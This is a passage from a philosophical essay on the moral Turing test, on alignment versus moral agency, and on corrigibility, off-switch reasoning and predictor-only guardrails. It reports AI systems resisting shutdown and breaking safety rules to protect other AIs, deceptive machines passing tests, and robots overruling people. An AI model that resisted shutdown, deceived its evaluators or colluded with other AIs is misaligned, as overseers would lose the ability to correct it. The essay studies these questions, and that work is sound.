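He argued on terms that favour computers, considering only *cognitivist* theories of ethics. On these theories, moral statements can be true or false, so an agent has to apply a principle to correct information. A computer seems well suited to this because it can add up benefits and harms faster than a person can. Kant's requirement that everyone could act on the same principle is partly a matter of logic, and a machine without emotions should easily be impartial.

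The difficulty is that computers have only data and not information, which Stahl defines as data with meaning. His example is someone who pushes an old lady off the pavement into the street. This could be attempted murder, but perhaps a reckless skater was coming, she had asked for a push, or a passing bird startled the person who pushed her. Whether she got across safely might also matter. Any situation contains endless facts, and no algorithm can settle in advance which are morally relevant. Stahl argues that people can pick out the relevant facts because people are part of the situation and help to create its meaning.

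Stahl follows Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. A computer would have to take part in moral talk to understand it, but it would have to understand it before it could take part, so the requirement is circular. Human beings avoid this problem by growing into a community and learning as they go, and he thinks a computer would need something similar, including a body, emotions and an ability to learn.

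He limits the argument to the computers of 2004 and says that extending it to all computers would require showing that no machine could ever grasp meaning. He calls the test useful for advancing the debate, but adds that if a computer passed, people would still have to work out what that meant for its moral status. He also concedes that if a computer passed Turing's ordinary test, there would be no good reason to think it could not pass the moral one.

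That concession has become important. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports a randomized, controlled trial of the ordinary test, and the title gives the result. On Stahl's own terms, the reason for expecting failure has gone. (GPT-4 was recognizable in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment, but nobody had asked it to pass for human.)

Language models may grasp meaning after all. They learn from an enormous record of how people use words, which is at least the right kind of material if meaning is use. Alternatively, passing may take less understanding than Stahl supposed. *RogueAI* notes that few researchers treat the casual passes of current models as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense.

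On moral questions, the experiments by Libert and colleagues point to the second conclusion. The models' choices changed with the wording of a dilemma, which means they were giving weight to irrelevant details. Although Stahl's prediction about the test now looks wrong, these models have the failing he described.

Using Stahl against the test is odd for another reason. If he had been right that only a computer that understood moral situations could pass, the test would have been a good one, because what counts against it is the possibility of passing without understanding.

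### Morality without an inner life

Beavers (2011), in *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, worries about what will happen to the word "moral" if people accept the test. He starts from the history of the word "thinking". Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Ray Kurzweil later suggested that Turing had been right, even though no machine had then passed Turing's test. In Beavers's account, researchers had come to interpret thinking as a kind of computation that machines can do. The word had gradually lost its association with thoughtfulness, insight and wisdom, so he can call his phone smart without supposing that it is wise.

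Beavers fears that the moral Turing test would do the same to morality. If behaving as moral people do is enough to make a machine moral, and a machine with no inner moral life, such as a conscience or a sense of obligation, could behave that way, then an inner moral life is not necessary to morality. In his title, Beavers calls this prospect ethical nihilism.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The easiest one to reject is the claim that the behaviour is *enough*. Doctors diagnose measles partly from a rash without believing that measles is just a rash, and judges could likewise treat good behaviour as a sign of something else. This answers Beavers's argument logically, but it may not relieve his worry about how ordinary usage changes over decades, since few people pay attention to philosophers' distinctions when they talk about everyday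 technology.

Others accept the conclusion, or something close to it. Semler, for example, argues that moral agency is possible without consciousness. On that view, Beavers regrets the loss of something that morality never required.

*When is any agent a moral agent?* rejects the test on grounds of responsibility. It defines a moral agent as one that others can appropriately hold responsible for its actions and their consequences. Judges cannot determine this from a transcript, since it depends partly on whether blaming the machine would make sense. The paper proposes replacing the test with tools for mapping the nature and extent of an agent's moral agency. Such tools suit a property that comes in degrees better than a pass-or-fail test does. However, Stahl thinks there could be good reasons to hold computers responsible even if they are not autonomous moral agents.

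### Bohn, Proudfoot and what a pass would prove

In 2024 the philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn defended the moral Turing test as "a good sufficiency test" for whether an AI acts morally. On his view, a machine that passes counts as acting morally, but one that fails might be acting morally too. His claim covers only acting morally, which is less than being a moral agent in the thick sense that includes responsibility.

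Several objections do not refute Bohn's claim, because a sufficiency test allows good agents to fail. The honest robot that admits to having no mother fails the conversational test, and so does a robot that interrogators recognize because it is kinder than people are. Stahl suspects that even some human beings would fail, because observers disagree about what is moral and because some decent people argue badly.

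Bad agents that pass the test, such as the deceiver or the robot that stops at the word "no", threaten its sufficiency. A defender can reply that a thorough enough test would catch them, which is easier to believe of a month in a flat than of ten short paragraphs. Arnold and Scheutz's point about single failures still applies, but a test can be good without being infallible. Alternatively, the defender can reply that a machine that always did the right thing would be acting morally whatever was going on inside it. A utilitarian could accept this fairly easily, but a Kantian could not.

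Bohn does not believe that machines are conscious. The University of Agder's *skeptical about conscious machines*, an article about his book on the philosophy of technology, quotes him comparing artificial consciousness to a great actor who plays Hamlet without becoming Hamlet. His acceptance of a test based on imitation is consistent with this view if acting morally does not require consciousness, though that comes close to the conclusion that alarms Beavers. Consciousness would still matter, because Bohn also says that much of the value in humans and animals lies in it.

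Diane Proudfoot replied to Bohn later in 2024, in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test*, and Bohn answered with a three-page rejoinder, *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025). What a moral test borrows from Turing's depends on how one reads his test, and Proudfoot's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, *The Turing Test* (2024), distinguishes three readings. On the behaviourist view, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. On the inductive view, success in the test is evidence that the machine can imitate, or perhaps duplicate, the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. On the response-dependence view, which Proudfoot herself has proposed, a machine thinks if people playing the game react to it as a thinking thing.

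Each reading has a moral counterpart, and the objections affect them differently:

- If being moral is nothing more than behaving morally, a machine that behaves well has no hidden fault for anyone to find. The price is that a hypocrite who never slips is as moral as anyone else.
- If passing is evidence of something further, the objections are about how strong the evidence is, and verification can add to it. Bohn's test could belong here, since someone who uses a behavioural test need not be a behaviourist.
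- If being moral depends on how judges react, the judges' prejudices become a serious problem. In Garcia and colleagues' experiment, people agreed less with an answer when they believed a machine had written it, so the same answer might count as more or less moral depending on whom they took the author to be.

The moral Turing test also has a different pass mark from Turing's original test. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing asked whether interrogators would decide wrongly as often with a machine as they do when a man pretends to be a woman. Allen, Varner and Zinser's machine passes if interrogators can't identify it more often than chance. This probably makes their test harder, because interrogators often catch human pretenders too. Aharoni and colleagues' participants usually identified GPT-4's answers, but without knowing how often they would have caught human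 pretenders, we can't tell whether GPT-4 would have failed by Turing's standard.

### Objections about agency, evidence and the standard

Some of these objections are about agency, and whether a machine that passes can be moral at all. Others are about evidence, and whether passing shows how the machine reasons and what it will do next. The rest are about the standard, including whether human-level conduct is the right requirement and who decides when a machine has met it. Arnold and Scheutz's objection about deception is partly about evidence, because a deceptive machine could pass, and partly about the standard, because an honest machine could fail.

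| Objection | About | Does the comparative version help? |
|---|---|---|
| A deceptive machine can pass | Evidence | No, if it hides its aims and behaves well |
| The reasoning stays hidden | Evidence | No |
| Stated reasons need not lead to the matching act | Evidence | Yes, if the descriptions of actions are accurate |
| One failure can undo earlier evidence | Evidence | No |
| An honest machine gives itself away | Standard | Yes |
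| People may demand more of a machine | Standard | Partly, since being better is no longer a fault but a draw still passes |
| Observers disagree about what is moral (Stahl) | Standard | No |
| Computers do not grasp meaning (Stahl) | Agency | No |
| Inner moral life becomes unnecessary (Beavers) | Agency | No |
| A moral agent must be open to responsibility (*When is any agent a moral agent?*) | Agency | No |

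Better testing can improve the evidence, especially if evaluators examine the system's internal workings as well as its conduct. They can also adjust the standard, though people who disagree about ethics will also disagree about where to set it. The objections about agency are harder to address. If a moral agent must have an inner life, or be able to answer for what it has done, then no amount of good conduct can establish whether a machine is one.

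All of Arnold and Scheutz's objections are about evidence or the standard. They ask how to evaluate the moral performance of autonomous systems, and someone could accept everything they say without having a view on whether a machine can be a moral agent. The gap that Estrada noticed between their two papers is therefore smaller than it first appears, because people working on alignment also want to know what a system will do and why.

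## Whether a machine can be aligned without being a moral agent

Estrada gives two reasons for separating the aims of alignment research from those of moral-agency research. He argues that a mere automaton can threaten humanity if it is misaligned enough, so people who want to prevent that can ignore its moral status. He also argues that a machine can be well aligned without being a moral agent, just as it can perform convincingly without being intelligent.

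His automaton is the paperclip maximizer, from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone gives a very capable AI the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. It can do this without hating anyone or having any idea of right and wrong.

The paperclip maximizer is neither aligned nor a moral agent, so it does not show that a machine can have one property without the other. To show that alignment does not require moral agency, Estrada needs an aligned machine that is not a moral agent. He asserts that such a machine is possible but does not describe one. He also does not mention a misaligned moral agent, which he would need to show that moral agency does not guarantee alignment.

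### The four combinations

Both of the missing examples are easy to supply.

| | Moral agent | Not a moral agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | A robot that respects a patient's refusal for good reasons and can answer for doing so | Software that warns emergency operators about likely heart attacks |
| **Misaligned** | A robot that decides humanity is immoral and ought to be replaced | The paperclip maximizer |

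The heart attack software is a real AI called Corti, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) describe in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. It analyzes emergency calls for links between the caller's breathing and speech and the risk of a heart attack, then gives its result to the operator, who decides what to do. Lives depend on these calls, and Corti helps with them without being a moral agent even in the thin sense.

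A misaligned moral agent could be wicked. A man who cheats pensioners out of their savings is a moral agent, which is why other people can blame him, and a machine with thick moral agency could be just as bad. It could also reject its makers' values on principle. The philosopher Eric Dietrich, whom van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote, has suggested that humans are "genetically hardwired to be immoral" and should leave the planet to machines that would be a vast improvement. If a robot built to look after people thought hard about ethics and came to agree with Dietrich, it would be acting for moral reasons, and it might defend them better than most of us could, but its makers would have failed to align it.

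In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said he expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to abandon the values its makers gave it. He argued that very clever people learn to treat the constraints society put in their minds as biases, and that a superintelligent machine could do the same with its fondness for humans. Muehlhauser replied that rationality is relative to goals, so a machine that valued human flourishing for its own sake would have no reason to think this irrational. Yampolskiy countered that some people are raised with the ultimate goal of serving God and drop it as adults. Muehlhauser, a former Christian, agreed that this happens but thought it might not happen to a machine with a more orderly design than a human mind.

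The religious example is weaker than it seems. Many people stop serving God because they no longer believe that God exists, which is a change of mind about a fact. A machine would have no similar reason to stop caring about people. Still, the exchange was about what is likely, and the fourth combination only has to be possible.

A machine can also reject its makers' values and still be aligned. If a company wants its care robot to frighten patients into buying extra services, and the robot refuses because this would be cruel, the robot has defied its makers but acted in line with human values, so it belongs in the top left of the table.

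### What follows from the four combinations

With the missing cases added, Estrada's argument shows that neither alignment nor moral agency entails the other. This is a fairly weak separation, because the two could still be correlated. Speaking French and living in France do not entail each other, for example, but people who live in France are much more likely to speak French.

Evidence that a machine has one property can be evidence that it has the other, even though neither property entails the other. In a population of 100 robots, 40 might be aligned moral agents, 40 neither aligned nor moral agents, 10 aligned but not moral agents, and 10 moral agents but misaligned. Half of all the robots are aligned, compared with 80% of the moral agents, so learning that a robot is a moral agent should make someone much more confident that it is aligned. With different numbers, the same discovery could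 make alignment less likely, for instance if most artificial moral agents came to share Dietrich's opinion of humanity.

Nobody knows the real numbers, but some evidence clearly bears on both questions. Libert and colleagues found that rewording a dilemma could reverse a model's choice. This is evidence that the model lacked moral competence, and also that a company could not rely on it to act in line with human values, since a customer might use the wrong wording.

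The argument also leaves open whether people can pursue alignment without the concepts they use for moral agents. The designers of a smoke alarm need a concept of fire, even though the alarm has none. Likewise, the designers of a care robot may not want it to be a moral agent, but they have to decide what it should do when a patient says no. They need to know what counts as a refusal, whether a confused person can make one, and who may decide for her if she can't. These are questions about responsibility and the patient's agency.

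Estrada is therefore right that aligning a machine and building a moral agent are different goals, and alignment researchers are not failing if they never build a moral agent. But this does not mean they can ignore what philosophers have worked out about moral agents.

### Behaving like a human and acting on human values

Estrada's puzzle about the moral Turing test also depends on the premise that value alignment is a special case of *behavioural alignment*, which means behaving indistinguishably from a human. He credits this premise to Allen, Varner and Zinser.

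The premise is plausible for single acts, since some human might have done any good thing that a machine does. It fails for conduct over time, because people often act against their own values. Suppose a conscientious carer believes that she should always ask patients why they are refusing their medicine, but one time in twenty she is too tired or busy to ask. Her chance of handling 100 refusals without a lapse is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A robot that asked every time would be doing what she thinks is right, and its record would strongly suggest that it was not human.

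A perfect imitation of the carer, by contrast, would skip the question on about five of the 100 occasions. It would be behaviourally aligned but would fall short of her values as often as she does. Value alignment and behavioural alignment therefore overlap, but neither is a special case of the other.

Imitation may also introduce traits much worse than forgetfulness. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warn that an AI with superhuman abilities and ordinary human instincts for self-preservation could be seriously dangerous. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating human drives may explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AIs, behavior that is hard to explain as a way of achieving their users' goals. If so, these systems are misaligned partly because they behave too much like people.

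One could save the premise by having the machine imitate only people's moral behaviour. But somebody would then have to sort the moral behaviour from the rest, and they could not do this by checking what people do. (What people's behaviour can reveal about their values is a large question in its own right.)

Estrada can give up the premise without losing much, since his argument for separating the goals does not use it and the standard he later defends does not depend on imitation. Giving it up does make his puzzle about the literature smaller, because showing that imitation cannot make a machine moral bears, by itself, only on alignment methods that rely on imitation.

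### Safety engineering in place of machine ethics

Some researchers conclude that nobody should try to build moral agents. Yampolskiy (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, argues that machine ethics is the wrong approach to safety. In his view, no ethical code could satisfy all of humanity, because ethical norms are not universal. Even passing the moral Turing test would not be good enough, because a machine that behaves only as well as a human will sometimes behave immorally. He wants machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding" rather than Moor's full ethical agents, which would debate right and wrong.

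In the interview with Muehlhauser, he compares this to product design, where the question is whether the product meets its specification. A military drone has to make an ethical judgement if it decides for itself whom to shoot, but not if it finds possible targets and waits for a person to decide. He fears that people who hand such judgements to machines will never get them back and, because nobody can punish a machine, will end up with "an immortal dictator with perfect immunity".

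Yampolskiy's proposals include confining a superintelligent AI and asking it only *safe questions*, which people could have answered without it. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that seem equally promising to her, and each would take three years to test. She asks the AI which to try first. A bad answer would delay the cure by three years, which could have happened without the AI. The answer is also only one bit of information, so the AI has very little room to hide a message in it. For machines that redesign themselves, he sets the harder challenge of having every new generation prove its own safety in a way outsiders can check.

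Replacing ethics with law does not remove the disagreement Yampolskiy complains about, since laws also differ between countries and some are unjust. Laws also leave a lot out. In many places it is presumably legal to keep recommending an upgrade to a confused customer who has already said no. Bengio and colleagues point out that laws are hard to write without loopholes, and that people work hard to satisfy the letter of a law while evading its spirit. A capable machine with a goal could do the same. To be law-abiding in the sense Yampolskiy wants, it would need some understanding of what the law was for.

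He told Muehlhauser that his own approach, safety engineering, works only for machines that are not fully autonomous, that fully autonomous machines can never be safe, and that people will probably build them anyway. When Muehlhauser asked whether this left any winning options, he said he saw no option that was both permanent and completely safe.

### The reasons for building moral agents

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins put the burden of proof on the other side, asking what artificial moral agents are supposed to be for. They mean robots that can reason morally without a person's input at the time, about more than safety and security. They go through the reasons machine ethicists have given and find all of them inadequate:

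- *Such robots are inevitable.* Robots will certainly work in places where moral questions arise, but so do therapy dogs, and nobody asks a therapy dog to reason about ethics. Being in a morally charged situation differs from having a moral role in it.
- *They will prevent harm.* Lawnmowers are dangerous as well, and the solution was to fit a guard.
- *Complex robots are too unpredictable to program in advance.* Then people should restrict where they use them. Nobody knows what move the Go-playing program AlphaGo will make next, and it doesn't matter, because all it can do is play Go.
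- *The public will trust them.* It is odd to promise both that a machine is unpredictable and that people can trust it.
- *They can refuse immoral requests.* Often it is unclear which requests are immoral, and a robot that overrules people restricts their freedom.
- *They will reason better than people.* This assumes that there is a standard of moral truth and that people know enough about it to recognize the improvement. People who leave moral decisions to machines may also get worse at making them.
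- *Building them will teach us about morality.* Human morality depends on emotion, circumstances and evolutionary history, so programming an ethical theory into a machine will reveal little about it.

"Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents" concludes that developers who want safe robots should call them safe robots, and proposes a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

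Their strongest point is about therapy dogs and Corti, because it shows that high stakes alone do not call for a moral agent. The advice to restrict the context is harder to apply now than it was in 2018. Bengio and colleagues describe leading AI companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents, which would plan and act on almost any task a person can do. An agent that answers customers' emails, handles their refunds and recommends products works in a much wider context than a program that can only play Go. Companies may be right to withhold such agents, but that is a different claim from saying that the agents would be safe without moral competence.

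Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan defended artificial moral agents in 2020. Sison and Redín (2021) report in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* that Formosa and Ryan accept that most dangerous machines need no moral reasoning, but think that some do, such as a self-driving car that may have to brake before any human could decide what it should do. Sison and Redín answer that people chose to put such cars on the road and could choose otherwise. They also doubt that a machine following an algorithm could ever be ethical, since it can choose the means to its goal but not the goal itself. In their view, a cash machine is reliable, but there is no point in calling it honest. This supports the view that a machine can be aligned without being a moral agent, because reliability may be all that customers want from a cash machine.

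### Fair principles in place of moral truth

Gabriel, whose distinctions between alignment targets appeared earlier, still uses moral and political philosophy but gives up the search for a true moral theory to program into machines. Every major theory either has consequences that most people find unacceptable or leaves too many cases open. Even if someone found the true theory, they would have no reliable way to convince everyone else. Reasonable people would still disagree, as the philosopher John Rawls argued, and building the theory into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagreed.

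Gabriel asks which principles people who disagree about morality could fairly choose for AI. He considers three ways of finding out. The first is to look for principles that people already share, such as human rights, even if they hold them for different reasons. A Catholic and a utilitarian, for example, might both say that a care robot must not hide medicine in someone's pudding. The second is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, so that nobody could favour themselves. The third is to combine people's actual views, for instance by voting.

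None of this requires the machine to be a moral agent, and in this respect Gabriel's approach separates the aims as thoroughly as Yampolskiy's does. But he thinks that the way engineers build a system limits which principles they can give it afterwards. Many systems learn by maximizing a numerical reward, which suits utilitarian principles better than principles about rights. To follow some other theories, including Kant's, an AI would have to understand what a reason is and test its own reasons. If people fairly chose such principles, their machine might need a good deal of moral competence.

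### A machine that is unsure what people want

Stuart Russell proposes designing a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which starts out uncertain what they are and treats what people say and do as evidence. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. Russell and his colleagues worked out this argument using a simple game about a robot with an off switch.

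Suppose the care robot is thinking of phoning the woman's son about a missed tablet. It believes there is a 70% chance that she would be glad, which it counts as 10 points, and a 30% chance that she would resent it, which counts as minus 10. It can do one of three things:

- It phones without telling her. On average this is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points.
- It does nothing, which is worth 0.
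- It says what it is about to do and gives her a chance to stop it. If she would resent the call she stops it, and the result is 0 instead of minus 10. On average this is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 points.

Deferring to her is best, and the result is general. If *u* is the value of an action to her, and she always knows her own mind, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)] \geq \max(\mathbb{E}[u],0).$$

The left side is the value the robot expects if she can veto the action, and the right side is the value it expects if it decides alone. The two are equal when the robot is certain whether the action is good, because then it can learn nothing from her veto. So a robot that is certain has no reason of this kind to defer.

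The robot does not need to be a moral agent for any of this to work, but the calculation assumes that the woman decides correctly. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth 7 − 10*e* points, so the robot does better by ignoring her once she is wrong more than 30% of the time. That might be the right conclusion on the evening when she is confused after a fall, but on other evenings a robot could use the same reasoning to overrule a competent woman whose choices it didn't understand. The formula cannot settle the old moral question of which mistakes entitle others to overrule someone, because many people think that she has a right to decide even when she decides badly.

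A robot that helps a woman take her tablets has to know whose preferences count. Her son may want to hear about every missed tablet, while she may want him to stop worrying. Russell wants machines to take account of everyone's preferences, so someone has to decide how to weigh them against one another. Gabriel adds that some preferences are malicious, and that people with few opportunities may have learned to want very little. A machine that gave these people only what they seemed to want would preserve that injustice.

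More recent criticism applies to Russell's proposal even when it is aimed at something else. Van Lier and colleagues object that someone has to choose the values, and this is still true of a machine that learns preferences, because someone has to decide whom it learns from. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, trace the danger to systems that pursue goals their designers never specified. They are especially worried about training that rewards a system for pleasing its evaluators, because it encourages the system to influence people. Russell's machine is meant to learn what people want without manipulating them, but it is still an agent with a goal, and it could meet that goal more easily by changing people's preferences.

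### A machine that accepts correction

An uncertain machine accepts correction because it might learn something. Researchers who work on *corrigibility* want a machine to let people correct it or switch it off even when it is confident that they are wrong. It should not resist them, deceive them or disable its own off switch.

It is difficult to make a machine accept being switched off, because a machine that is off cannot achieve its goal. If the care robot expects to earn 100 points for finishing its evening round and none if someone switches it off, it has a reason to stay on. Its makers could give it points for being switched off. If they give it fewer than 100, staying on still earns more, and if they give it more, it has a reason to alarm people into switching it off. At exactly 100, both outcomes earn the same, but then it has no reason to mention that the switch is broken. Bengio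 and colleagues cite 2026 experiments in which AI systems did resist shutdown when they had not yet finished their objectives.

Even if engineers solve this and the robot accepts every correction, it still needs to know who may correct it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins introduce the question of which requests a robot should refuse with the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a retired burglar persuades his care robot to help him steal. They show that the answers are rarely obvious. When an elderly man asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine, it is unclear whether bringing it would respect his choice or help him harm himself. In another of their examples, a woman who has been drinking runs to her car to escape a violent partner, but the car detects the alcohol and won't start.

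A corrigible robot can refuse some requests without resisting being switched off. It might decline to help Frank with a burglary, for example, and still let him shut it down. This distinction deals with many cases but not all. Frank might have the robot's settings changed so that it no longer objects to burglary, and a robot that accepts every correction would accept this one. Or he might switch it off while it was calling an ambulance for his neighbour. To rule out such cases, the makers have to decide who has authority over the robot and for what purposes, rather than leave that decision to whoever has the controls.

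Alignment researchers may have a reason to avoid giving machines thick moral agency. A robot that acted on its own moral judgement might refuse a correction it thought was wrong, as a good nurse might refuse an order. Sometimes it would be right to refuse, but nobody yet has a reliable way to tell those cases from the ones where its judgement is faulty. However, a moral agent can also have moral reasons to defer. A junior doctor may accept being overruled by a consultant because she knows that she is inexperienced and that the hospital could not run otherwise, though she would still refuse an order to poison someone.

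### A machine that only predicts

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed *Scientist AI*, a machine with no agency and no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could help scientists with research, including research on safer AI. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the risk was too high.

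The Scientist AI design depends on the difference between explaining what people say and imitating it. A language model trained on a thousand web pages containing the claim "missing one tablet is harmless" learns to repeat it. The Scientist AI would record that the claim appeared on a thousand pages, then work out the best explanation for that. The claim might be true, the writers might have copied one another, or a company might have paid them. In the 2026 version, training also never rewards the system for what happens after it gives an answer. It can predict that people will panic if it forecasts a bank failure, but it gets no reward for causing or preventing the panic.

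The 2026 guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% if it stays silent and 3% if it answers. The odds are then 1 to 99 and 3 to 97, so answering roughly triples them. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the two odds is about 1.1, and the system withholds the answer if this logarithm is above a threshold.

Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause harm even behind the guardrail. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones that are equally accurate, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. For illustration, if one in a billion were dangerous and training increased this a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million. The claim that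 both numbers are small is not part of the proof and rests on further arguments, such as that a dangerous predictor would need to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many questions.

Such a predictor is about as far from a moral agent as a capable AI could be. It can report that most people say torture is wrong, but Bengio and colleagues offer no guarantee that it would discover moral truths, if there are any. People therefore have to specify what the guardrail counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. If they list only injuries and illness, the guardrail may allow crushing the woman's tablet into her pudding, since this makes a hospital stay less likely. It will block this only if somebody has listed deceiving patients as a harm. Setting the risk threshold is also a moral choice, because a lower threshold prevents more harm but blocks more useful help.

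Bengio and colleagues do not claim to have dealt with misuse. Someone could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what happened. The 2025 proposal relies on guardrails, security measures and laws to prevent this. The proof also does not cover errors caused by too little data. *AI Safety* treats the design as one component of a larger system that would still need independent verification and operational controls.

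*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues more generally that no program can correctly label every agent safe or unsafe. Given any labelling program, someone can write an agent that runs the program on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts, making a dangerous request if the label is "safe" and a harmless one if the label is "unsafe". Limiting the program to agents that it can judge correctly doesn't help, according to the paper, because something then has to identify those agents.

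The result is less damaging to a guardrail than it first appears, because a sufficiently cautious guardrail could err only by blocking something harmless. Labelling this agent unsafe would be an error of that kind. But such a guardrail would sometimes stop a robot from doing its job, and someone could die if that job was calling an ambulance.

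## Judging machines by the standards used for people

The proof that no program can correctly label every agent safe or unsafe resembles an objection that Turing answered in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society. Logicians had shown that, for certain systems of logic, no machine can sort every formula into provable or unprovable, so a machine built to do this must sometimes give no answer. According to the objection, a mathematician would keep looking for new methods of proof and eventually reach an answer, so people must have something that machines lack.

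Turing replied that the machine deserved "fair play". Its designers could have it occasionally give a wrong answer instead of no answer, just as mathematicians sometimes make mistakes when they try a new method. People overlook these mistakes and let the mathematician try again, but Turing thought the machine "would probably be allowed no mercy". The theorems show roughly that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", but they set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that makes mistakes.

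Turing also asked that machines be allowed contact with people, so that they could adapt to human standards. He argued that mathematicians need years of training, and even then most of them add little to what humanity knows, so nobody should expect a machine to work everything out alone. He suggested starting with chess, because the opponent's moves provide the contact automatically.

Estrada bases his proposal on this lecture, which he thinks alignment researchers have overlooked. They mostly ask how to constrain machines, whereas Turing asked people to change how they judge and deal with machines.

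### Two readings of Turing's test

Under what Estrada calls the benchmark reading, a machine passes Turing's test if a judge cannot tell it from a person. The moral Turing test uses the same benchmark for morality, so the objections to imitation apply to it.

Estrada prefers to read the Turing test as a demand for equal treatment. A machine passes his Fair Play Turing Test (FPTT) when it meets the standards people use to judge a human at the same task. On this reading, conversation matters only because people already treat it as a sign of intelligence in one another.

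To reach the benchmark, the care robot has to pass for a carer. To pass the FPTT, it has to do what an employer would ask of a carer, such as bringing the right tablet at the right time, recording refusals and telling the nurse when something is wrong. It can admit that it never had a mother and still pass, but it fails if it crushes the tablet into the pudding, because a carer who did that would be in serious trouble.

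Fair play also requires judges to hold machines to the same standards as people. Few people wonder whether a stranger they are chatting with is merely imitating conversation, so a judge who raises this doubt about a machine may have changed the standard. Estrada makes the same complaint about the hostile questioning common in demonstrations of Turing's test, since an intelligent person might also do badly under it.

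It is less clear that Turing meant his test this way. Estrada argues that Turing already believed computers could think, because a universal computer can do the work of any other machine and the brain is a machine, so the test only had to remove the judges' prejudice. Estrada calls this argument sound, but philosophers dispute whether the brain is that kind of machine. The design of the test partly supports him, because the interrogator cannot demand practical demonstrations. But Turing (1950) also admitted that the odds may be weighted too heavily against the machine. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by his slow arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail because it thinks in its own way. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does succeed. This concession is odd if the purpose of the test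 is fairness. Estrada also acknowledges that the phrase "fair play for machines" does not appear in the 1950 paper.

His proposal can still be a good one if Turing never had it in mind.

### A robot on the pavement

Estrada's main example is the delivery robot. In 2017, San Francisco lawmakers restricted these robots on the city's pavements, citing safety and the priority of pedestrians. Estrada thinks it makes little sense to compare such a robot with human beings in general, since it neither has nor needs their intellectual and moral capacities. He suggests looking instead at the robot's job and the standards people already use for that job.

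He does not work through the example, but it could go as follows. The task is to carry a bag of groceries along a public pavement to a customer's door. People expect a human courier to keep to a reasonable pace, give way to anyone unsteady, leave dropped kerbs clear for wheelchairs, deliver the right bag unopened, and stop if she knocks somebody over. A robot passes if it does all this as well as an acceptable human courier, even though everyone can see that it is a robot. Passing would show that the robot is fit for this job on this kind of pavement, but not that it is a moral agent or that anyone should trust it with a confused patient's medicine.

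Some of these standards have to be adapted for machines. A courier who knocks someone over should apologize and help them up. A robot without arms can't help anyone up, but it can stop, call for help and keep a record of what happened. Somebody has to decide whether that is good enough, because requiring equal standards does not settle the question.

Fair play also applies to how the public treats robots. Passers-by often bully service robots, and Estrada wants the robots protected, although he finds it implausible that they can suffer. Turing's second request suggests one reason to protect them. A robot that has to learn how to behave on a pavement from the people it meets there will learn little of use from people who mistreat it.

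### Acting for a principal

Debates about robot rights have usually focused on personhood, which tends to require abilities such as telling right from wrong. Most scholars agree that robots do not qualify. Estrada considers treating service robots like service animals instead. But animals can suffer, and service animals help disabled people use places they otherwise could not, whereas delivery robots help companies serve their customers.

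Estrada finds a closer match in the law of agency, following a 2011 book by Samir Chopra and L. F. White. There, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of a *principal* and has a duty to serve the principal's interests, as a lawyer does for a client. (The word has a different meaning in "moral agent".) Whether an agent may act depends on how faithfully it can represent the principal and on what the role permits. A city could ask whether the robot reliably carries out the shop's instructions, and what anyone who delivers for a shop may do on a pavement. It could answer both questions without deciding whether the robot is a person. Estrada would treat social media bots in elections the same way, by asking what any campaign representative may say.

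This framework has a gap, because the support agent that pushes an upgrade on a confused customer may be serving its company faithfully. Human agents also have duties to other people, which is why a lawyer must not lie to a court even if her client wants her to. A robot's role would need similar duties, and these would account for most of what makes its conduct moral.

Estrada is more worried about creating an underclass. Agency law developed partly from the law of slavery and indentured servitude, and he asks whether rights based on social roles would be a "3/5th compromise for robots". The original US constitution counted three-fifths of a state's enslaved people when allotting seats in Congress. He answers that lawyers and accountants remain full persons while they act for others. A robot could also gain status gradually, first acting as principal for other robots and eventually for itself.

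That answer shows that a person can act as someone else's agent, but lawyers are already persons before they take on clients. A robot that acted for itself would need interests of its own, and people would then have to ask whether it was a person. The delivery robot is nowhere near having such interests. A city can allow it on the pavement much as it allows vans on the road, and its "right" to be there may amount to little more than a permit for its owner.

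### Whether imitation has gone

Estrada's delivery robot example avoids the objection to imitation, because nobody mistakes the robot for a courier. The objection still partly applies to conversation, because he says that a machine shows a minimal degree of alignment, for instance with the norms of conversation, when it can go undetected under human questioning.

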